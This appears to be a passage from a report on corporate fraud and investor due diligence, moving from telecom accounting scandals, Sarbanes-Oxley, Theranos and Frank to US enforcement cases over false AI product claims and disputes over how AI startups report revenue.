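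Martina Hund-Mejean, who joined Lucent as treasurer, told Treasury & Risk (2002) that salespeople had sidelined the finance department and that warnings from some of its staff about customers' ability to pay had been ignored. Lucent used up $2.2 billion in cash in the last three months of 2000.

An accounting rule should have limited the practice. A supplier that lent to a customer with no other source of income could not book the sale until it was repaid or sold the loan, according to RCR Wireless News' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*. But Winstar had other income and had raised billions of dollars elsewhere, so the rule may not have applied to it. Investors also had trouble seeing how much suppliers were lending. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* noted that equipment makers reported such deals in many different ways, and put Lucent's credit commitments in 2000 at $5.7 billion.

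### WorldCom: running costs booked as assets

WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance carrier in the United States, paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. These fees are running costs, which reduce profit in the year a company pays them. In 2001, executives began recording a large part of the fees as assets, as if WorldCom had built something that would last for years.

If a company pays $100 million in fees and spreads them over ten years, it reports a cost of $10 million in the first year, and its profit that year is $90 million higher than if it had reported the whole cost at once. EBITDA, a popular measure of profit that leaves out the gradual write-off of assets, is higher by the full $100 million. Internet News' *Qwest Swaps At Heart of SEC Probe* reported at the time that WorldCom had inflated its EBITDA by almost $4 billion, and investigators later found billions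 more in false entries.

Arthur Andersen audited WorldCom as well. An investigation commissioned by WorldCom's board found that the company had repeatedly refused to let Andersen see its general ledger, the full record of its accounting entries. Andersen privately rated WorldCom a maximum-risk client but did not insist on seeing the ledger. WorldCom's own internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, got access to it and found the improper entries in the spring of 2002. When the chief financial officer asked Cooper to postpone the audit, she went to the audit committee instead. WorldCom announced the error on June 25.

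### Conflicts of interest and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and in the 1990s many audit firms also earned large consulting fees from the companies they audited. In 2000, Andersen received $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. An audit firm that challenged such a client could lose both its audit and consulting fees. Staff also moved between audit firms and their clients. Global Crossing's head of finance had been Andersen's partner on the company's audit before he joined it.

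Many stock analysts worked for banks that earned fees from the companies they rated. Jack Grubman, a well-known telecom analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, recommended WorldCom's shares and attended some of its board meetings while Salomon was selling its bonds. In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over biased research, and to separate their analysts from their bankers. Despite these conflicts of interest, some analysts questioned Qwest about its capacity sales before the SEC investigated, according to Light Reading's *Qwest Called on Global Crossing*.

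Underwriters are paid when an offering goes ahead, which gives them a reason not to look for problems that would stop it. Their legal duty to investigate is supposed to outweigh that incentive, and WorldCom became the main test of that duty. Banks sold nearly $12 billion of the company's bonds in May 2001 after little investigation. When bondholders sued, the banks argued that they were entitled to rely on the audited accounts.

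In 2004, a federal judge ruled that the banks that underwrote WorldCom's bonds could not rely on its audited accounts if there were obvious warning signs. WorldCom spent a smaller share of its revenue on fees to other carriers than AT&T or Sprint did, which anyone could have calculated in a few minutes from published figures. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether this should have made the banks suspicious, but the banks settled for about $6 billion before a verdict.

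President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on July 30, 2002, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Many of its rules address weaknesses in these cases:

- Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years.
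- Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor and must have a way to receive complaints from staff such as Olofson.
- Managers must assess the company's controls over its accounts, which should make it harder to backdate contracts or hide side agreements. At larger companies, the auditor must test these controls too.
- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms.
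- Companies that publish their own measures, such as "Cash Revenue", must show how they differ from the official figures.

These rules would not have prevented every failure. Martin had been in charge of MicroStrategy's audit for only about four years, and the SEC blamed the auditors' excessive trust in managers rather than consulting fees. At Global Crossing, the required people reviewed and approved the disclosure. The Act also applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities, so most of its protections don't cover investors in a private funding round.

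### Did telecom companies cheat more than internet companies?

Povel and colleagues list WorldCom, Qwest, Global Crossing, Lucent and the equipment maker Nortel as prominent telecom frauds, and note that investigators found little false accounting at internet companies. In line with their model, they suggest that internet companies could raise money without lying, while telecom investors still studied the accounts and avoided companies with bad news. Several other explanations are possible.

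Telecom companies had much more debt than internet companies, which gives managers another reason to hide bad results. Global Crossing alone ran up $12.4 billion in debt, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, calculated that telecom companies accounted for 25.8% of the value of all corporate bond defaults in 2001, more than any other industry. A large bankruptcy also makes fraud easier to discover, because creditors and court-appointed trustees go through the records to recover money, as Winstar's trustee did. Small internet companies that ran out of money often had nothing left worth suing for.

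Telecom companies also had more opportunity to commit accounting fraud. They had network assets, 20-year contracts and other carriers with the same problem, so swaps were easy to arrange. Investors judged many internet companies by their number of visitors or users rather than their revenue, and exaggerated user numbers would not appear in a list of accounting frauds.

Another explanation is short-term pay, which Wang and colleagues also linked to fraud in good times. Qwest, for example, paid bonuses only for periods in which staff met their revenue targets. Povel and colleagues object that Andrew Hertzberg's model, which is based on such pay, does not explain why telecom and internet companies differed. The model could explain the difference if telecom managers' pay depended more on reported revenue, but nobody has shown this for the companies Povel and colleagues name.

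The contrast may be smaller than it looks. According to charges that Time Warner, AOL's parent, settled for $300 million in 2005, the internet company inflated its advertising revenue with round-trip transactions, paying other companies that then bought advertising from it. Homestore, a property website, did much the same. MicroStrategy sold software but was also building an internet information service, so it could be counted in either group. Five well-known telecom cases are weak evidence of how common fraud was in the industry, and the study of companies going public by Wang and colleagues is a better reason to take the model seriously.

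### Theranos: a technical claim that investors did not test

In later booms, much of the money went to private companies, whose investors had to arrange most of the checking themselves. Theranos told investors that its machine could run a full range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It raised more than $700 million, mostly between 2013 and 2015. The SEC alleged in 2018 that the machine could perform only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests the company offered, and that Theranos ran most of the rest on equipment bought from other manufacturers. In 2022, a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

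Some investors deliberately avoided checking. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the DeVos family, testified that her office had not called Theranos's business partners or visited one of its testing centres. She said they feared Holmes would not let them invest if they investigated too closely. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos in October 2015, found that executives at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, one of Theranos's partners, had overruled a laboratory expert's doubts partly because they feared losing the deal to a rival, CVS.

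Investors could check Theranos's claims with a simple test. Google's venture fund sent an employee to a Walgreens for a Theranos blood test, according to Bill Maris, who headed the fund at the time. Staff there wanted to draw ordinary tubes of blood from the employee's arm, and the fund did not invest.

Holmes also deceived the investors who wanted evidence. Theranos gave them favourable reports on its technology that carried the logos of drug companies such as Pfizer, although Pfizer had not written or approved them. A phone call to Pfizer would probably have revealed this. The failure to check also harmed patients, who, as Dyck and colleagues point out, received wrong diagnoses and delayed treatment.

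### Frank: a buyer that asked for proof

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, bought Frank, a company that helped students apply for financial aid, for $175 million in September 2021. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, claimed that it had 4.25 million users. The true number was under 300,000, so the bank paid more than $580 per user instead of the roughly $41 it thought it was paying.

JPMorgan did ask for proof, in the form of a list of users with their personal details. Javice first objected that this would violate the users' privacy, then asked Frank's head of engineering to create an artificial list. The engineer refused, and a mathematics professor made one for $18,000. Because of the privacy objection, the bank agreed to let an outside data company examine the list on its behalf. That company counted the records and confirmed that their fields were filled in, but did not check whether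 the people existed.

JPMorgan discovered the fraud after the purchase, when it sent marketing emails to about 400,000 of Frank's supposed users. Only 28% of the emails arrived, compared with the usual 99%. A jury convicted Javice in March 2025. At the sentencing, the judge said JPMorgan also had itself to blame for its poor due diligence.

DeVos's office did not look for independent evidence, whereas JPMorgan looked for it but received a forgery. Competition for deals can cause the first kind of failure by itself. The second also requires a founder willing to forge evidence, and might happen to a careful buyer in any market. But both investors were vulnerable because all the evidence they relied on came through the founder. If JPMorgan had insisted on emailing a random sample of a few hundred users before it signed, it would probably have discovered the fraud in a day.

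If due diligence were measured by hours spent or documents reviewed, JPMorgan would score well and Google's fund might score badly, although the fund's check was much better. The forged list would count as one of JPMorgan's documents.

### Can failed companies show that booms cause fraud?

All these companies are famous because they failed, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose investors skip important checks in 80% of deals during a boom, and this has no effect on fraud. Investigators would still find skipped checks in about 80% of the frauds, and would plausibly blame them each time. To show that skipping checks mattered, researchers would have to find that it was less common among honest companies funded at the same time. Investigators rarely study those companies, because nothing went wrong.

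The telecom and software cases also only weakly support the idea that investors in a boom are too rushed to check. The auditors at MicroStrategy, Qwest and WorldCom had months or years to check, but failed because they trusted managers, accepted a refusal or did not get the relevant facts. The WorldCom bond sale is better evidence of haste, as are the investors and partners who were afraid of losing a deal with Theranos.

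The timing is more informative. Qwest's swaps grew in 2000 and 2001 as demand for capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing's peaked in the first half of 2001, a year after technology shares had begun to fall. Povel and colleagues' model predicts this pattern when business has worsened but investors still expect growth. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that managers lie when they are about to miss their targets, whether or not investors check less in a boom. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study companies that missed their targets in an ordinary year, when investors had plenty of time to ask why.

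## Enforcement cases over false AI claims

Since March 2024, US authorities have charged several companies and founders with lying about AI products or the businesses built on them. Court papers in these cases sometimes describe what investors asked before they invested and what they were told, so they are a useful record of due diligence as well as fraud.

### From small fines to prison sentences

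The SEC's first cases over AI washing were against two small investment advisers. Delphia claimed to use machine learning to predict which companies and trends would take off, and Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC found both claims false, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). When SEC examiners asked Delphia about its claim during a routine inspection in 2021, the firm conceded that it had not built the algorithm it advertised.

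Later cases involved more money and, in some of them, prison.

| Company | Charges announced | Claims in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | March 2024 | AI that guided investments | Settled without admitting or denying the findings; penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Joonko | June 2024 | Customers, revenue and AI for recruiting | Founder indicted |
| Kubient | September 2024 | AI that detected fake views of advertisements | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; one year and one day in prison |
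| SKAEL | September 2024 | Revenue and other sales figures | Founder indicted |
| Presto Automation | January 2025 | AI that took restaurant orders without human help | Settled without admitting or denying the findings; no penalty |
| Nate | April 2025 | AI that completed online purchases | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| PGI Global | April 2025 | AI that traded cryptocurrency and foreign exchange | Founder sentenced to 20 years in prison |
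| iLearningEngines | April 2026 | Customers and revenue | Former chief executive and finance chief indicted |

Only the Kubient and PGI Global cases have established guilt. An indictment means a grand jury, which hears only the prosecutors' side, found enough evidence for a trial. A settlement proves even less. The SEC used to forbid companies that settled from publicly denying its charges. It has dropped that rule, even for old settlements, according to Securities Docket's *SEC Alleges Crypto Asset Fraud Scheme Involving "Proprietary AI-Based Trading Bots"*.

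The Joonko, SKAEL and iLearningEngines cases at least partly involve claims about customers or sales, which any accountant could check without knowing how AI works. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleged in *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged* that SKAEL's founder raised over $40 million while misstating revenue and annual recurring revenue. A grand jury indicted the founder in January 2024, two months before the SEC's first AI-washing settlements, but the indictment stayed sealed until September.

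Kubient sold shares to the public, which makes its case more troubling for investors who rely on official safeguards. The company stated in its offering documents that its software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the software had analysed no actual data. Kubient's underwriters could have asked for the test results and then called the customer whose data the company had supposedly analysed.

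The PGI Global case is weak evidence about professional investors because the company sold "memberships" to the public. It promised guaranteed returns, which was a sufficient warning whether or not the AI existed. The company raised about $198 million and did almost no trading. The founder took more than $57 million for personal expenses and paid earlier investors with later investors' money, as Nisli describes.

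Presto told investors that its system for taking restaurant orders was fully automated, but it needed people to complete orders and relied partly on another company's technology. The SEC treated this as negligence. Three months later, prosecutors brought criminal charges against Nate's founder over similar claims. Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, whose law firm represented Presto, see this in *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* as a sign that prosecutors have become more confident about AI cases. A simpler explanation is that Nate's founder, according to prosecutors, took elaborate steps to hide the truth.

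### Nate: a test that measured the wrong thing

Nate made a shopping app that it said could complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. The SEC (2025) alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2021 by telling investors that AI placed the orders, when contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were typing them in by hand.

At least one investor did check. Before investing $4 million in April 2020, a venture fund that the SEC calls Investor A had an employee buy something through the app, and the purchase went through. The employee then asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time.

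The test purchase could show only that the order arrived, which it would have done whether a neural network or a contractor processed it. Saniger's answer was also oddly worded, since it covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the entire world. A more careful investor might have asked how many of the previous week's orders had gone through without human involvement.

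The investor would have needed records of very few orders to check that count. If at least 93% of orders had gone through automatically, the chance that two randomly chosen orders both needed a person would have been at most 0.5%. Getting honest records was harder. Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and sometimes said the data were a trade secret, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. An investor could have offered to sign a confidentiality agreement or send an outside expert, and treated a refusal as a bad sign.

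There were also ways to check without Saniger's help:

- Saniger told another fund that the app processed an average order in 10 seconds. Manual orders took much longer, so the fund could have timed a few.
- Nate's engineers had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete their orders promptly. An investor could have avoided this by ordering from a friend's account.
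- Nate eventually used hundreds of contractors to process purchases. An investor who looked through its payments to suppliers might have wondered why an automated service needed so many people.

The SEC's complaint doesn't mention any investor trying these checks. In June 2021, Nate closed a second round of about $34 million, including $5.4 million more from Investor A. On June 11, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor that month.

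The second round closed during a boom in venture deals, when investors were spending unusually little time in meetings with startups, according to Fu and Taylor's phone data. That fits the idea that booms weaken due diligence. But investors had already missed the problem in the first round, which closed in the opening weeks of the pandemic, when many funds were nervous. Haste may have made things worse in 2021, but it can't fully explain why investors missed the problem.

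In June 2022, the technology news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's AI. Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors got nothing back.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for November 5. The SEC's parallel civil case has moved more slowly because the agency first had to serve the papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel call this the first case over AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

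### Joonko: customers who could have been called

Joonko sold software that was supposed to match job candidates with employers. Its founder, Ilit Raz, allegedly raised about $27 million with false claims about the business. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, by Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, compares the SEC's complaint with the criminal indictment. The SEC alleges that Raz lied about Joonko's customers, users, revenue and technology, including a claim that it used seven AI algorithms. The indictment also alleges false claims about customers and revenue but cites no specific false claim about AI.

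That difference is probably because some false claims are easier to prove false than others. A prosecutor can show that a customer did not exist by calling the supposed customer as a witness, but showing that a company did not use seven algorithms may require experts to agree on what counts as an algorithm.

An investor could have done the same much earlier. Raz allegedly invented customer testimonials and purchase orders, so a call to almost any company on the customer list could have exposed Joonko. The investor would have had to find the phone number independently, since a founder who forges testimonials could also give out a friend's number. Raz also allegedly forged a bank statement. Investors can guard against this by getting statements directly from the bank, as auditors routinely do.

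According to the SEC, an investor confronted Raz in mid-2023, but only after Joonko had the money. Investors can more easily be suspicious at that stage because they already own shares and can't lose the deal to a rival.

### iLearningEngines: warnings in published accounts

iLearningEngines claimed to sell AI software for training and automation. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in April 2024 by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money first and looks for a private company to merge with later. The merger valued it at $1.4 billion. It reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023, and prosecutors allege that it made up at least 90% of this. If they are right, its real revenue was at most $42 million.

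iLearningEngines allegedly used an old method to create apparent revenue, sending money from investors and lenders to supposed customers who then sent it back. Employees, friends and relatives of the company's staff allegedly controlled many of these customers, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). Former chief executive Harish Chidambaran and former finance chief Farhan Naqvi face ten counts, including securities fraud and wire fraud. Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026) reports the allegation that they fabricated "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue.

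Many people had reason to examine iLearningEngines before the merger, and some could see more than the public could. Marcum, its auditor since 2020, could ask to see contracts and bank records. But in June 2023, the US audit regulator fined Marcum $3 million for poor quality control, and the SEC fined it another $10 million. The SEC found that Marcum's background checks on new clients relied on the clients to disclose their own problems. The executives also allegedly deceived Marcum by pretending that iLearningEngines could not access the accounts of a customer it secretly controlled.

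An investment bank, Lincoln International, received $650,000 for an opinion that the merger price was fair. It based the opinion on a multiple of reported and projected revenue, so the opinion was reliable only if those figures were. Almost all of iLearningEngines' revenue came through one unnamed "Technology Partner". In November 2023, SEC staff asked whether this partner was a related party, meaning a business with close ties to the company or its managers. The company replied that the partner was not, and the merger went ahead.

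Hindenburg Research's *iLearningEngines* showed in August 2024 how much an outsider could learn. Hindenburg was a short seller, an investor that bets on a share price falling. It found the following in company filings, foreign business registers and old web pages:

- In 2023, the partner collected $389.4 million for iLearningEngines and charged it $388.2 million for services. The relationship therefore brought in only $1.2 million, and even that merely reduced a debt. In March 2024, the company had $800,000 in cash.
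- iLearningEngines reported $138 million of revenue from India for 2022. Its only Indian subsidiary reported about $853,000 for the year to March 2023.
- A bank loan agreement revealed the partner's name, Experion. An archived copy of Experion's website from 2020 listed Chidambaran as its American contact, at his home address.
- One unnamed customer paid the company $50.3 million a year and received about $30 million a year from it for data.

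None of this was conclusive on its own. For example, the small Indian subsidiary did not prove that the sales were false, because a parent company can book foreign sales itself. But the ratio of cash to revenue, which anyone could calculate from the company's filings, was a reason to ask more questions.

The lender was especially well placed to ask them. In April 2024 it agreed to lend up to $40 million, and Experion signed a contract with it agreeing that the bank would be repaid first. A basic search on Experion might have turned up the old web page that Hindenburg found. Lenders normally examine cash more closely than shareholders do, but the prospect of a stock exchange listing may have reassured this one.

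The SPAC's shareholders had a much easier choice, because they could take their money back before the merger. They withdrew 98% of it, leaving $5.9 million of the original $287.5 million. Most SPAC shareholders were withdrawing their money from almost every merger at that time, so these withdrawals don't show that they had spotted a fraud.

iLearningEngines' shares fell by as much as 60% on the day of Hindenburg's report, which the company called misleading (Sapienza, 2024, *ILearningEngines Shares Tumble as Hindenburg Says It's Short*). Executives allegedly responded by giving a lender a false confirmation of a contract and making more circular transfers of money. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2024 and left more than $50 million in unpaid liabilities.

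The alleged fraud began in 2019, so it went unexposed for about five years while the company was private but for less than five months after the listing. Short selling can explain much of the difference, because short sellers make money by finding false claims. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and Hindenburg stated that it would profit if the shares fell. But prosecutors with access to the company's records later made much the same allegations.

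### Who found out

| Company | Check that would probably have exposed the claim | Did investors make it before paying? | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Asking to see the algorithm at work | Its clients were ordinary savers who could not inspect it | SEC examiners |
| Nate | Looking at the records of a few random orders | One fund asked about human involvement but accepted the founder's answer | Journalists |
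| Joonko | Calling customers; getting statements from the bank | Apparently not, or not independently | An existing investor |
| iLearningEngines | Comparing revenue with cash; looking up the main partner | Apparently not, although SEC staff asked about the partner | A short seller |

None of these checks required much technical knowledge or more than a few days, so the cases don't support the excuse that AI is too complicated for investors to investigate. In each case, the important evidence came through the company, as it did at Frank, and someone eventually looked for evidence elsewhere.

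Enforcement cases can't show how often due diligence works. If a fund catches a founder lying and declines to invest, there may be no loss, complaint or case. Even if investors caught nine out of ten founders who lied, court records would mostly involve the ones they missed.

### False claims to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against a company that made a claim without good evidence for it. That makes it easier to challenge claims about what an AI product can do.

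In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the tool was right 53% of the time.

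Investors could take the same approach and ask a company what evidence it had when it first published a number. But the FTC's record, like the SEC's cases, depends on politics. In December 2025, the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, as part of the Trump administration's effort to remove obstacles to AI.

### Investors who sued

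Shareholders can also sue listed companies, usually in a class action for everyone who bought shares in a certain period. Cornerstone Research, which tracks these suits with Stanford Law School, counted 7 related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The 2024 figure was about 7% of the 225 federal and state suits filed that year. Historically, courts have dismissed roughly half of federal securities class actions, and most of the others have settled, so very few suits establish whether anyone lied.

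*The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) describes two suits in which courts ruled that companies' claims about their technology were specific enough to sue over, rather than mere promotion. Opendoor, which buys and sells homes, stated in its offering documents that its pricing algorithm could adjust quickly to market conditions. Shareholders alleged that it could not, and that the company relied on people instead. Upstart, an online lender, claimed that its AI had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy.

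Christie and Manningham represent shareholders in such cases, and they write as if the companies' claims had turned out to be false. But at this stage, judges assume that the shareholders' factual allegations are true and decide only whether those allegations would amount to a violation. A false claim is also easy to confuse with a bad forecast. Both companies ran into trouble when interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and a model can be better than its competitors and still do badly in conditions its training data didn't cover.

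Investors in iLearningEngines had less success. They sued in October 2024 over allegedly inflated revenue, and later accused the company of using round-trip transactions with a partner. A federal judge permanently dismissed the suit on March 20, 2026, because the shareholders had not shown that the transactions or the relationship with the partner were improper, according to Law360's *Walker v. Chidambaran et al*. The auditor, Marcum, also avoided liability. The judge also found that the investors had not adequately alleged intent or that the supposed fraud caused their losses, according to Chidambaran's lawyers, Miller & Chevalier (2026).

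Less than a month later, a grand jury indicted Chidambaran over what appear to be largely the same transactions. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because prosecutors can demand bank records before they charge anyone. US law generally stops shareholders from demanding a company's internal documents until their suit survives a motion to dismiss, and the judge refused to lift that restriction even partly, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the firm that represented the independent directors. The shareholders therefore had to describe the fraud in detail without seeing the records that would show it, which weakens the argument that investors can skip due diligence because they can sue later.

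### Puffery and the careless investor

Companies accused of AI washing often argue that their claims were puffery, the legal term for promotion too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. There is a good case for this defence. If founders risked prison for calling a product "intelligent", honest ones might say very little about products that were still improving, and investors would learn less. Companies also use "AI" for everything from simple statistics to advanced language models, so people can honestly disagree about whether a product uses it.

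The defence is weak when the claim is a specific figure. Saniger gave the figure of 93% to 97% in answer to a direct question about human involvement, and it was either roughly true or it was not. His lawyers might have more success arguing that he did not intend to deceive. Prosecutors acknowledge that he bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so he could argue that he sincerely expected it to work. That would help explain his forecasts, but not a false statement about what the app was already doing. Prosecutors will also point to the secrecy and the VIP list, which would make little sense if he thought his claims were true.

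Another common argument, that venture funds are professionals who should have checked, matters more in private fraud suits than in government cases. In many private suits, investors have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the false claim, and a court may be unsympathetic to a fund that ignored obvious warnings. The government does not have to show reasonable reliance, and the jury in the Frank case convicted Charlie Javice even though JPMorgan's checks were poor.

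The difference makes sense because if a victim's carelessness excused fraud, founders would have the most freedom to lie when investors were most rushed. But the rule also means that a conviction doesn't show that the investors did adequate due diligence. They may have been negligent with other people's money even though they were victims of a crime.

Investors can avoid part of the argument about puffery by putting the claim in the contract. Rhinesmith and colleagues recommend that buyers examine the substance of AI claims, consider hiring specialists and get the company to confirm important claims in the deal documents. A founder who says "fully automated" in a pitch may hesitate to sign a statement that people handled fewer than 7% of orders last month. That hesitation is probably more useful to investors than the right to sue. By the time Nate's investors learned the truth, the company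 had almost nothing left to pay them with.

### Why the number of cases is a poor measure

The rise in AI cases could reflect more fraud, more enforcement or just a new label for the same kinds of cases. In 2024, the SEC's then chair, Gary Gensler, made AI washing a public priority. In February 2025, under new leadership, the agency replaced its crypto and cyber unit with one whose remit includes AI fraud. Since then, its enforcement director has promised to go "back to basics" by focusing on false accounts and disclosures, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the agency may be scaling back enforcement overall. Investors could therefore have less protection overall even if the number of AI cases rises.

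Whether a case counts as AI fraud also depends partly on how prosecutors describe it. Debevoise points out that the charged conduct at iLearningEngines did not itself concern AI, but prosecutors presented the case in their press release as one about the AI boom. Ten years earlier, the same case would probably have counted as ordinary accounting fraud.

The companies in these cases are also very different from those that receive most of the money. Nate, Joonko and SKAEL together raised about $109 million, less than 0.2% of what Anthropic raised in the second quarter of 2026. They are easier to prosecute than a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) because one founder at each company controlled most of what investors heard, and the alleged lies were about simple facts. A large developer has real products and customers, and lawyers who review its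 announcements. If it exaggerates, it is more likely to choose a flattering test or an unusual definition of revenue than to invent a customer. Such choices may mislead investors without breaking the law.

The cases also come too late to measure current due diligence. Saniger answered Investor A's question in February 2020, but the SEC didn't file its complaint until April 2025. The iLearningEngines indictment came seven years after the alleged fraud began. If investors are missing similar lies in 2026, many of the charges may not come until the early 2030s.

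## How AI companies report revenue

Startups describe their revenue with several measures that are easy to confuse. Audited revenue covers a completed period and follows published rules on when a sale counts, and an outside accountant has tested it. Accounting standards do not define the popular alternatives. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent month or so, scaled up to a full year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day, and contracted ARR adds signed contracts that are not yet producing revenue.

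### One startup, four numbers

Suppose a startup sells AI software to law firms. Its monthly subscription income rose steadily from $100,000 in January to $800,000 in December, totaling $5.4 million for the year. It also charged $600,000 for setting up the software, $400,000 of it in December. By the end of the year, it had signed further contracts worth $10.4 million a year, all starting the following spring.

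| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audited revenue | $5.4m + $0.6m | $6m |
| ARR | $0.8m × 12 | $9.6m |
| Run-rate revenue | ($0.8m + $0.4m) × 12 | $14.4m |
| Contracted ARR | $9.6m + $10.4m | $20m |

All four numbers are true, but an investor who values the startup at 25 times revenue would get $150 million using the first and $500 million using the last.

This startup's sales grew eightfold during the year, so its audited total for the year is a poor guide to the next year's revenue, and ARR is probably more useful. The run-rate is too high because it counts December's setup fees as if the startup earned them every month. Contracted ARR could be a good forecast or a very bad one, depending on whether the new customers can cancel before they start paying.

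An investor who asks for a list of contracts with start dates, cancellation terms and payments so far can work out all four numbers in a day or two. The founder makes a false statement only if she mislabels a number, for example by calling the $20 million "ARR".

### The dispute over contracted revenue

In October 2026, founders and investors were arguing about how AI startups report revenue. Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reports complaints that companies do not clearly separate active business from contracts that have yet to generate sales. The complaints also concern what companies tell employees and customers, who see the headline revenue figure but can't ask for the list of contracts.

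A similar question came up a year earlier at 11x, which sells AI sales agents. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that the company had counted the full yearly value of contracts that customers could leave after a short trial period. Investors who don't know about the exit clause can't discount the figure for it, and may be paying for a year of revenue from a customer who has agreed to only a few months.

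Companies have a reasonable case for reporting contracted revenue. A large hospital group may need nine months to install software it has already agreed to buy, and ignoring that contract would understate demand. Accounting rules have listed companies report a similar measure called remaining performance obligations, the value of signed contracts not yet recorded as revenue. Anthropic's filing includes this measure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The complaint is therefore mainly about labels and cancellation terms.

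Competition for funding makes revenue labels less reliable. A company that honestly reports $9.6 million of ARR looks about half as big as an identical rival that reports $20 million, and an investor in a hurry may never learn why. Founders therefore have a reason to adopt the loosest definition that others use, even if none of them set out to deceive investors.

### Builder.ai: revenue a quarter of what investors heard

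Builder.ai, a London company, sold a service for building apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In late 2024, a group led by Viola Credit lent it $50 million.

Early in 2025, Manpreet Ratia replaced the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, as chief executive, and the company reviewed its past sales. It had put its 2024 sales at about $220 million, but according to press reports, the review found about $55 million. The figure for 2023 fell from $180 million to about $45 million. In May 2025, Viola seized $37 million from the company's accounts. The company could no longer pay its staff and entered insolvency proceedings.

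Different definitions of revenue can't easily explain a fourfold gap in the figures for a completed year. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, had billed each other roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024, which would be a round-trip transaction. VerSe denied this.

A lender has more power than a shareholder once something goes wrong, because it can usually take cash if the borrower breaks the terms of the loan. But Viola, like the equity investors, put its money in before it learned of the problem. A new manager with full access to the books and no need to defend the old numbers found the gap.

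### Gross and net revenue

Two honest companies can also report different revenue from identical sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $30, and running the service costs the developer $50. A developer that books the sale gross reports $100 of revenue and $80 of costs, while one that books it net reports $70 of revenue and $50 of costs. Both make $20 of profit, but the gross method shows 43% more revenue and a lower profit margin (20% instead of 29%).

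Under US accounting rules, a company must record a sale gross if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and net if it is only helping someone else make the sale. Accountants look at factors such as who is responsible to the customer if the service fails and who sets the price. These questions require judgement, especially when two companies share the work.

Anthropic books sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft gross, meaning at the full amount customers pay, and records the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. It treats these companies as distribution channels for a service it provides itself, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI books only its 20% cut when Microsoft sells its models through the Azure cloud. It also pays Microsoft 20% of its other revenue but reports that revenue before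 the deduction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Using both methods can be correct, because Microsoft sells the models on Azure as part of its own service.

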